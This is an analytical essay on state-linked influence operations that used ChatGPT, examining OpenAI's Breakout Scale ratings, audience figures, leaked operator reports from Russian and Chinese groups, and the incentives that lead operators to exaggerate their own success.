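| Zero Zeno | May 2024 | Israel | Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites | 2 or lower |
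| Storm-2035 | August 2024, again in June 2025 | Probably Iran | X, and at first also Instagram and websites | First rating missing, then 1 |
| Stop News | October 2024, again in October 2025 | Russia | Its own websites and social media | 3, later cut to 2 |
| Sneer Review | June 2025 | Probably China | TikTok and X | Low 3 if the engagement was real |
| High Five | June 2025 | Philippines | TikTok and Facebook | 2 |
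| VAGue Focus | June 2025 | Probably China | X | Low 2 |
| Helgoland Bite | June 2025 | Apparently Russia | Telegram and X | High 2 |
| Uncle Spam | June 2025 | China | X and Bluesky | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line | October 2025 | Probably China | Mostly X | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | China | Social media | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | China | X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Russia | Its own website and social media | Low 3 |
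| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Russia | Outside news outlets, with hoaxes and fake audio | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | Iran | Outside publications, with comments on social media | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| A2Z | 2024 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Rwanda-based network | 2024 | Rwanda | Social media | Missing |
| Sponsored Discontent | February 2025 | China | Outside news outlets and social media | Missing |
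| Fish Food | February 2026 | Russia | Telegram and X | Missing |
| "Cyber special operations" | February 2026 | China | Fake accounts on many platforms | Missing |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Of the 18 rated operations, 16 relied on their own accounts or websites, and none of those scored above the low end of three. The two that placed stories in outside publications scored a four and a five. Having a website doesn't seem to have helped much. IUVM, which published its articles on its own site, scored no higher than the operations that posted on X, and the Burke Institute only just reached a three.

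The ratings in the table agree with OpenAI's conclusion. But seven operations in the table have no rating, and five of the 30 are absent, assuming OpenAI counts an operation once even if it came back after a ban. The most important gap is Sponsored Discontent, one of two Chinese cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Its operators got anti-American articles in Spanish into Latin American news outlets, sometimes as paid content. It is a third placement operation, and the only one from before October 2026. It can't have scored a five, since Dark Clark was the first to do so. If it scored a four, the pattern would look considerably stronger, but if it scored a two, one of the three known placement operations would contradict the pattern.

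### A result partly built into the scale

An article in a mainstream outlet can get a four on the scale even if few people read it, while fake accounts have to win over real strangers to get even a three. OpenAI's finding that planted stories tend to have high ratings is therefore partly a result of how the scale is defined.

In October 2024, for example, OpenAI gave the Russian operation Stop News a three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the British sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year later OpenAI cut the rating to a two.

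The correction was reasonable, but OpenAI made it without any new information about the audience. The operation's articles on those British sites had reached the same people in 2024 either way. The correction concerned whether somebody at the sites had agreed to publish them. That is worth knowing, and the scale is supposed to capture it, but it doesn't show how many people read the articles.

The best reply to this objection is that fake accounts can also earn a four if a reporter believes a viral post and writes it up, or a five if a candidate repeats the post at a rally. None of the 16 operations managed either, and the scale's wording can't explain that, because it allows for both.

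A fairer comparison would ignore the placement itself and look at what other people did afterwards, since a fake account gets no credit for its own first post. Dark Clark still stands out on this test because a Polish politician responded to the story. Bogus Bylines looks less impressive. Outlets promoted its articles, help that none of the 16 other operations got, but few readers reacted publicly. A gap of two categories would be hard to defend on that evidence alone.

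### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

The two rated placement operations took the top two places among 18. If the channel made no difference to the rating, the chance of this would be only 1 in 153, so luck is a poor explanation even though there are only two such operations.

A bigger problem is that an operation counts as a placement case only if it succeeds in placing something. Bot Mutiny's comparison concerns operations that "land content in real media outlets", which requires an editor to accept the content. An operation that pitched 200 articles and had every one rejected would not qualify. OpenAI might classify it by whatever it did on social media instead, and its failure would then lower the average for fake accounts. The comparison could therefore make planting stories look more effective than it is.

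The accounts of the case don't say how many pitches the Iranian operators wrote to get almost 100 articles published. OpenAI could supply the number, because the operators drafted their pitches in ChatGPT. Placement is a dependable method if they wrote 120 pitches, but laborious and only occasionally successful if they wrote 2,000. Even without that number, almost 100 published articles show that the operators' success wasn't a fluke.

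All 30 operations also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI caught them all. Fake accounts that post batches of ChatGPT's comments minutes apart are fairly easy to catch. A fake-account network that wrote its own posts, or used a model on its own computers, would never appear in OpenAI's records, and such networks might be more competent. If so, these 30 operations make fake accounts look less effective than they are.

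But the same bias affects placement. An operator who writes good English and pitches articles without AI is also invisible to OpenAI, and may do better than the Iranians did. It's hard to say whether OpenAI misses more of the best fake-account operations or more of the best placement operations. The safest reading is that OpenAI's pattern holds for operations that use commercial chatbots and get caught, which are a large group but not all influence operations.

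### Money and staff

Better-funded operations may choose to plant stories, and may reach further simply because they have more money. Dark Clark, for example, paid researchers in Latin America and ran campaigns in several countries, whereas when Storm-2035 returned in 2025, somebody generated about a dozen posts at a time for X.

The Iranian operation's split rating is the best reply, because the same budget paid for both the articles and the comments, though probably not equally.

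Some well-resourced operations also relied on fake accounts and gained little audience. Spamouflage has been active since at least 2019, and OpenAI's investigators called it the most intensively researched influence operation in the world. Yet little of its activity "has ever been reported as reaching authentic audiences", in a passage that The Atlas News quotes. After five years, its rating was two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its rating would help show whether money can make fake accounts work, but it is one of those missing from the table.

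### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI chooses which operations to report publicly, decides what each one's main channel was and then rates it. Ben Nimmo, who invented the scale, is also one of the investigators who apply it. They know how an operation worked when they rate it, so an investigator who believes that planted stories work better than fake accounts might lean towards a rating of four in a doubtful case.

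OpenAI, which sells a tool that writes text, also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. If propaganda succeeds or fails mainly because of who distributes it, the company whose tool helped write it looks less responsible. CyberScoop made a similar point about the June 2026 report on fake accounts that opposed American data centres, noting that OpenAI wants to build such centres and "is not a neutral party".

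In OpenAI's defence, it has publicly lowered a rating when outsiders proved it wrong. It also hedged its rating of Sneer Review, a Chinese operation that posted on TikTok and X. The operators had generated 220 comments about a video that displayed only 199, which suggested that most of the visible reaction came from the operation itself. OpenAI rated the operation a low three on the condition that the likes and views were real, and said it would lower the rating if they weren't. A company trying to make its cases sound important would have little reason to do this.

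Outsiders can also check much of the evidence. Journalists, for example, named the outlets that ran the Iranian articles. It would be better to give the public evidence on each case to two or three researchers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rating, and to publish their scores beside it. These researchers would have no product to defend, though they would still know which channel the operation used.

### Counting the audience without the scale

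Most of these objections would matter less if plain audience figures supported the same conclusion. OpenAI has published quite a few such figures, almost all for operations that ran their own accounts.

| Operation | Published audience figures | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, on its return | 150 to 350 views for a typical post on X | No likes, shares or comments on typical posts |
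| Sneer Review | About 10,000 views for a typical post by its main X account, and 25,000 likes for two TikTok videos | Operators wrote many of the comments and may have faked likes too |
| High Five | From under 100 to over 1 million views for a TikTok video | Operators flooded the videos with their own comments |
| Stop News | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos | No sign that anyone shared the videos or that the media cited them |
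| Helgoland Bite | 1,755 subscribers on Telegram and over 27,000 followers on X | Followers may not see or read a post |
| Bogus Bylines | No readership figures for the articles | The outlets' follower counts say little about readers |
| Dark Clark | No readership figures for the press stories | A politician's response doesn't reveal how many people read them |

These figures don't show that placement reaches more people. The roughly 100 Iranian articles would have needed about 2,550 readers each to match the views of the Stop News videos on YouTube. Some may have had that many, but an opinion piece on a specialist website can easily have far fewer. If most of the views on High Five's best video were real, that one video may have had a larger audience than all the Iranian articles combined.

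The figures for fake accounts are probably inflated, though. Operators can buy views and likes, and some counts may include the operators checking their own work. The readers of a weekly newspaper in Florida, by contrast, are mostly real people who live there. A platform may also count a view when somebody scrolls past after a few seconds, while a person who opens a newspaper column might spend five minutes on it.

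OpenAI's evidence therefore supports the claim that planted stories get into more respectable places than posts from fake accounts, and sometimes provoke a response there. The evidence that more people see them is much weaker.

### Why distribution may matter more than text

OpenAI's best evidence on this point comes from Fish Food, the Rybar campaign, in which different accounts posted similar comments written by ChatGPT. Some comments got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The same model had written them for the same people, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain such a large difference. OpenAI concluded that the main causes were probably other factors, "notably the popularity of the accounts which did the posting".

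This isn't a proper experiment, because the operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts. But it has an advantage over the comparison of the 30 operations, which differed in language, country, subject and budget. It also doesn't depend on the Breakout Scale.

Even before chatbots, an operation could hire people cheaply to write comments, so a shortage of comments seldom held it back. The difficulty was getting strangers to look at them. For example, High Five, which promoted President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, generated several hundred comments to post under one ABS-CBN News story. The story already had about 23,000 comments, so if the operators posted 500, they wrote roughly one in every 46. None of High Five's comments that OpenAI found online got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most got none.

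A newspaper or a popular account already has readers who visit out of habit and assume that someone there has checked who the writer is. An operator who places an article there reaches those readers and benefits from their trust.

Nimmo argued in May 2024 that distribution was the harder problem. KQED quotes him as saying that operations had to get their content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". His only evidence then was from failures, since none of the operations in OpenAI's first five cases had found a real audience. That is consistent with his argument, but also with the operators simply being bad at propaganda.

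The cases from October 2026 were a better test, because they included two operations that had found a way to distribute their stories. Both scored higher than anything OpenAI had seen before. Nimmo had warned in 2024 that operations could fail for years and then "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". OpenAI found Dark Clark only after Peruvian schoolchildren had seen the portraits.

Posting in volume can still add reach, however. If an operation's posts on X get about 250 views each, as Storm-2035's did, 1,000 of them would get about 250,000 views, roughly as many as the Stop News videos got on YouTube. AI makes the extra posts almost free. But this works only if new posts keep reaching new people. If the same 250 people see all of them, or the viewers are mostly other fake accounts, the operation gains very little. Platforms also tend to remove accounts that post in bulk, and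 had already suspended many of those behind Nine—emdash Line.

### What reach leaves out

Some operations don't need a large audience. The people behind VAGue Focus posed as journalists and consultants on X, but they seem mainly to have wanted information. They translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents. One reply from the right official would have made the operation a success. OpenAI rated its public posts a low two on the Breakout Scale and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest.

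Reach is also a poor measure of harm to an individual. Sneer Review's operators spread a video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film, and they wrote comments to make it look as though many people were shocked. The video could do more damage if a few hundred people in Baloch's own community saw it than if a million people elsewhere did, but the larger audience would rate higher on the Breakout Scale.

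An operation's reach is the number of people who come across its message. It persuades someone only if that person believes or does something they otherwise wouldn't have. An operation must reach people to persuade them, but reach is far from enough. Two studies of Russian operations help show how much reach and persuasion can differ.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Darren Linvill, who commented on the October disclosure for NPR, had already studied how AI affected a propaganda website. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025, PNAS Nexus) examines DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories taken from other publications, so the researchers could compare its articles from before and after the change.

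Researchers found that DC Weekly published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using the model. In their experiment with 880 American adults, the articles written with AI were about as persuasive as the older ones.

The evidence on output is a before-and-after comparison of a single site, so it can't rule out that DC Weekly also hired more people or received more money that autumn. The experiment provides stronger evidence on its own question, but participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, and hardly anyone might have opened them otherwise. A site could also double its output without attracting any more visitors.

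The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI helps propaganda reach people. But readers found DC Weekly's later articles no less convincing than the earlier ones, so bad writing is probably not why an operation has a small audience. This answers one possible objection to Nimmo's argument, namely that AI-written propaganda fails because it is badly written.

DC Weekly, a website that posed as a news outlet, is also an exception to the pattern in OpenAI's cases. The BBC reported in December 2023 that members of the US Congress had repeated a false story on the site that associates of President Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts. The story spread from the site without first being planted in a respectable newspaper, and it would rate a five under Nimmo's wording. Placement may still be the more reliable way to reach politicians.

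### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The other study measured whether exposure to fake accounts was associated with changes in people's opinions. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans during the 2016 campaign and again after the election for *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*, published in Nature Communications. The participants had agreed to link their Twitter accounts to their survey answers, and the researchers worked out which posts from Russian influence accounts could have appeared in each person's feed.

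In the last month of the campaign, each participant could have seen an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with about 106 from national news media and about 35 from politicians. The average overstates a typical user's exposure, because 1% of participants accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian accounts. If that split held in the final month, the other 99% could have seen an average of little more than one Russian post a day.

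The most exposed people were mainly those who already identified strongly as Republicans. Because the Russian accounts had favoured Donald Trump, much of their audience needed no persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence that a well-known operation can reach many people without visibly changing their minds, but it doesn't prove that the posts had no effect on anybody. The researchers could not randomly assign people to see the posts, and a sample of about 1,500 might miss a small effect. They also studied only Twitter, and did not test the effect of Russia's separate theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which newspapers covered for weeks.

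The result may not carry over to planted articles. The participants' feeds contained about 26 posts from national news media for every one from a Russian account, which could mean that an operator would have reached them more effectively by getting a story into the news. People may also give more weight to a column in their local paper than to a post by a stranger. But somebody who reads a column by Ervin B. Hoskins has probably read dozens of others about the same war, and one more may make no difference.

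Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read a Hoskins column under a real newspaper's name, the same text as a post from an unknown account, or, as a control, something on another subject. They would ask everyone about the war beforehand and again a few weeks later, and then explain who had written the column. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the newspaper's name adds to persuasion, separately from the readers it brings. The experiment would probably need several thousand participants, because a single opinion column is likely to have a small effect.

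## What other operators' internal reports have shown

Before Dark Clark, OpenAI had found that operators in at least five influence operations used ChatGPT for internal paperwork. Four of the operations were apparently Chinese and one was from the Philippines. OpenAI also reported that an operator in the Burke Institute case repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of posts on the operation's Telegram channels, perhaps as material for a report. Leaks have exposed much larger collections of internal documents, above all from the Social Design Agency, a Russian PR firm that works for the Kremlin. Outsiders have often confirmed that operators did roughly what they described, but have found much less support for the results the operators claimed.

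### Sneer Review's performance review

The people behind Sneer Review, the Chinese operation on TikTok and X, had ChatGPT write a performance review of their own work. It covered timelines, target platforms and routine tasks, starting with logging into each account to check its activity. OpenAI compared the review with the accounts' online activity and found that the two closely matched.

The match confirms that the operators did the work, but not that it affected readers. One of the operation's Facebook videos had more than 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which suggests that somebody faked the likes. Fake likes could mislead a superior who judged the operators by them.

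The operators' paperwork revealed less about who employed them. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. The operators also generated an essay on how officers should live up to Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. It was written in the style of a public security document, which points to the police instead.

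The operators also generated dozens of hostile comments about *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. They then wrote a long article claiming a widespread backlash against the game and posted it on an online forum, where people looking for outside evidence of the backlash could have found it.

### The "cyber special operations" reports

A case from February 2026 is a closer parallel to Dark Clark. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the Communist Party's critics and foreign opponents. OpenAI found campaign material online, but none of it seemed to come from its own models. Without the reports, OpenAI would have had little reason to connect that material with the user.

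The best evidence concerns Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on a campaign that covered five of the plan's six themes. According to the report, the operators had launched a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, beginning in late October.

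The hashtag is strong evidence of who ran the campaign because it appeared in only a handful of posts, which almost nobody liked or shared. The user could have learned of a more popular hashtag from the news.

OpenAI looked for traces of the user's other claims, with mixed success.

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", with personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to the Chinese network Spamouflage in May 2024 |
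| A false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A Voice of America report on fake obituaries and gravestones, and an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts resembling the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Thousands of false complaints that led X to restrict Hui's account | A restriction on the account in November 2025, but no proof of the complaints |
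| A visit to a dissident by operators posing as American immigration officials | No published trace |
| Forged papers from an American county court, meant to get content or an account taken down | No published trace |

These matches vary in strength. Voice of America published its report on the Jie Lijian hoax in October 2023, so the user could have read about the hoax and taken false credit for it. X might have restricted Hui's account for another reason.

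The user's unit sometimes reported its failures too. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user also noted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. A contractor hoping for a new contract would probably have left these figures out. A police unit's budget may depend less on how popular its posts are, and evidence of resistance might even help it ask for more staff.

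### Data Center Bandwagon

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work reports that were mostly about keeping accounts active. In one report, about Facebook, the operators planned to give each persona a believable daily life and to test different topics and audiences. They also planned to buy advertisements, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

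The account of these reports includes no claims of success, so there was little to confirm beyond the methods. OpenAI's examples of published posts come from X, so it is unclear how much of the Facebook plan the operators carried out. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

### Instructions from above

Two cases from February 2026 show what superiors told operators, which the public accounts of Dark Clark don't include. In Trolling Stone, users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A for-hire operator in Pakistan pasted into ChatGPT instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. In No Bell, a user probably based in Russia wrote articles about African politics and pasted in a manager's edits and detailed feedback.

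A quota of 20 posts is easy to set and check, but operators can meet it even if nobody reads the posts. Trolling Stone's typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions.

Both operations did better with real news sites. No Bell's articles appeared on African sites, many under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and a national research database and found no trace of him. Because of their placements on real news sites, OpenAI put both operations at the low end of category four on the Breakout Scale, and it put Fish Food at the top end of category three.

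These ratings raise the number of rated operations that planted stories from two to four, and they show that the October 2026 operations were not the first to score a 4. All four operations scored at least a 4, while none of the 17 rated operations that relied on their own accounts or websites did. The scale still favours planted stories by design, but the pattern is now less likely to be due to chance.

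### A scam with daily reports

Scammers have also used ChatGPT to write internal reports. In Date Bait, a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia, the scammers used a fake dating service to take money from Indonesian men. They had ChatGPT generate daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. They also tracked the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". At least one user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

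The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The revenue figure may still be more reliable than an influence operation's view counts, because a supervisor can see whether the money arrived. The kill values were only forecasts, and a worker could have inflated them to look busy.

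### The Social Design Agency's files

The Social Design Agency is best known for Doppelganger, a campaign that began in 2022. Its staff copied the websites of newspapers such as Bild and The Washington Post, added one false story to each copy and posted comments on social media to send people there. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to Süddeutsche Zeitung in Germany and Delfi in Estonia.

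Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). The agency's staff listed their comments in spreadsheets and usually took a screenshot straight after posting. CEPA, an American think tank, put the total at 33.9 million comments in the first third of 2024.

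That number is somewhat doubtful because it works out to about 280,000 comments a day, and Rid says the agency had slightly more than 100 staff. Each would have had to post roughly every ten seconds for eight hours a day, weekends included. Rid thought the irregular timing in the logs suggested that people were doing the work by hand. Either bots or outside contractors posted most of the comments, or somebody inflated the total.

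The agency also measured success by how often Western journalists exposed it. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work, and in some documents the authors boasted of being exposed before giving any figures for what they had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Russian presidential administration used the name Doppelganger, which the people who exposed the campaign had given it.

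This makes commercial sense because a client who pays for anonymous comments can't easily tell who wrote them or whether anyone cared, while a newspaper article about a dangerous Russian campaign appears to show both. Rid argues that Russian military intelligence could have proved the success of its 2016 leak of Democratic emails from the press coverage alone. The Internet Research Agency had unimpressive engagement figures and would have struggled to prove its own success if nobody had exposed it.

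*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a Lund University study (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), reached a similar view of the agency. It found that some Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used countermeasures against the campaign to strengthen its own position. Dark Clark's operators could use OpenAI's October announcement in the same way, by citing the first category five rating in a status report and omitting the part about false credit.

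Exposure has some value as a measure if the client wants Russia to look powerful. According to one message in a later leak, the more influence campaigns Russia took part in, "the stronger the image of a global Russian power". Anxious coverage serves that aim, and Rid accepts that this effect is real. But such coverage doesn't show that German readers of a fake Bild article changed their minds about Ukraine.

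The agency also claimed credit for other people's posts. According to Finchannel, the agency's records list a meme mocking President Zelensky as its own creation. Elon Musk shared the meme on X, and other users reshared it 86,000 times. The coverage mentions no draft from before the meme first appeared. The agency also claimed, without good evidence, that the American politician Marjorie Taylor Greene may have amplified its material. It followed American debates closely and repeated themes that were already popular, so a politician could easily have made the same point without seeing its posts. Rid concluded that he could not treat the agency's claims of credit as proof.

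The files are more reliable on methods. Researchers had tracked Doppelganger's advertisements on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, for years, and CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) found the same calculated use of Meta's advertising system in the agency's own documents.

### A second leak

Delfi obtained a smaller set of files in 2026. Jewish World Review counts 73, dated from May 2023 to April 2026. They include a report on "Operation Pig's Head", in which a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a long list of news articles at the end of the report. The report also contains unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before the group delivered them, that only somebody close to the operation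 could have had.

Another report concerns a fake news video claiming that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. The operators estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views, but RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* could not verify that number. Two posts that were still online had about 2 million and 1.5 million views, together only 4% of the claimed total, though other posts may have disappeared. The operators also credited 19 contractors with more than 10 million views, which is easier to believe.

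The agency may not have written the report. RFE/RL links the hoax to the agency, but gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, attributes the report to Storm-1516, another Russian group that spreads fake news stories. Zakharova, a Kremlin official, had shared the report in a chat, so it could appear in the leak even if the agency didn't write it. Dark Clark's claims about Argentina pose the same problem.

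### Why operators exaggerate

Suppose a client pays a firm $50,000 a month and will renew for a year only if the last campaign reached ten million people. The campaign reached one million, and there is a 5% chance that the client would discover a lie. If the firm tells the truth, it loses the contract. If it lies, it has a 95% chance of earning $600,000, or $570,000 on average. The penalty for being caught would have to exceed $11.4 million before honesty paid better.

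Competition makes this worse, because a firm that honestly reports one million views may lose its client to a rival that reports 86 million. Over time, the firms that survive are likely to be those that exaggerate. Sales pitches add to the pressure to exaggerate. VSquare describes a video, apparently aimed at potential partners, in which the Social Design Agency promises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". A user in the Fish Food case drew up plans for interference campaigns in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no matching activity there, perhaps because nobody bought the plans.

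The superior may not want to check either, since officials also report to someone. In early 2025 Sofia Zakharova, who oversaw the agency's work for the Kremlin, told a colleague about preliminary agreements with "major Israeli media outlets" to feature experts put forward by Paul Vallely, a retired American general, and estimated the chance of success at 90%. Laine and colleagues identified one result, an interview with Vallely on a regional Israeli radio station. Vallely told them he didn't recall the interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entity.

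Rid says that people who ran influence campaigns in the Cold War also overstated their evidence that the campaigns worked, and later admitted that they had wanted money and promotions. He adds that people in Washington and Brussels can make money by exaggerating the threat of disinformation, so both the operator and the person exposing the operation may benefit from a frightening claim.

Operators can exaggerate less when clients can check their claims. High Five's operators told clients that they had created five TikTok channels to promote President Marcos, and OpenAI found all five.

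### Leaks compared with account records

A leak can supply a whole archive, including budgets, spreadsheets and messages between colleagues, and several newsrooms can examine it independently. Some of the 2024 files overlapped with documents the US Justice Department published that September, which is good evidence that at least those files were genuine.

But the leaker chooses what to hand over. Rid noticed that information about the American media organisations the agency had impersonated seemed to be missing. He said an American intelligence service might be expected to remove it, but stressed that this was speculation and that the agency's security was poor enough for others to have got in. Many files also lacked dates or the names of their recipients. According to Forbidden Stories, the journalists who authenticated the Politology files compared them with earlier investigations and consulted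 European security sources. That is a sensible way to detect a fabricated archive, but it could miss one altered figure in a genuine spreadsheet.

An AI company doesn't have to trust an anonymous source. OpenAI knows which account submitted a text and when, and the timing matters a great deal in cases like the campaign against Takaichi. But outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, so they can't search the Chinese user's status reports for failures that OpenAI left out, as Rid could search the agency's spreadsheets.

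Leaked archives and account records would be most useful together. An archive might contain the finished report that a superior received, while the account records would contain the rough notes it was based on. Comparing them would show whether the operator, ChatGPT or a manager had added an exaggeration.

### The risk of disbelieving too much

Operators' reports contain many inflated figures, but outside evidence supports some of their claims. Although the pigs' heads report reads like a boast, a Serbian court convicted three men over the attack and found that Russian intelligence had directed them.

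Later events supported another claim in the second leak. Before 23 January 2025, Zakharova wrote that a statement by a former French general, Dominique Delawarde, was ready, and summarised its message as peace on Moscow's terms. That April, the Russian state news agency TASS published an interview in which Delawarde predicted that the war would wind down "under Russian conditions". Zakharova could not have taken the idea from the interview, which had not yet been published, but Delawarde may have held these views anyway.

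Dismissing true claims could do the most harm when the claims are about harassment. The Chinese user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm these effects but still warned readers to take them seriously. The X accounts of three targets were still active on 30 November 2025, but that doesn't show what happened to less prominent people, or how the three felt about threats sent in private messages. Investigators should probably demand strong evidence before accepting a claim of millions of views, but act on much weaker evidence when a named person may be in danger.

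### Whether operators will change their habits

Publicity hasn't yet stopped operators from using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI described Sneer Review's performance review in June 2025, but the Chinese law enforcement user still asked for help with a status report that October, and Dark Clark's operators were reporting on events as late as May 2026. High Five's operators apparently tried several times to return after OpenAI banned them. Some operators may have stopped, but OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

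Operators can already move to a private model. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that teams can run on their own computers, yet the user polished those reports in ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI noted the irony of Chinese operators using an American model to criticise American AI, and said it did not know why they had done so. The user may have found that ChatGPT wrote better reports.

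Operators are less likely to stop writing reports, because the people who pay them want to know what they are getting. A private model would hide the drafts from an AI company, but operators would still have to send the finished report to a superior, and somebody could leak it from there. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova demanded to know why the Social Design Agency's head had kept notes of closed meetings. By June 2025, staff were disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops and planning to switch to Russian-made VPNs. The chats in the second leak were very likely captured from Zakharova's account.
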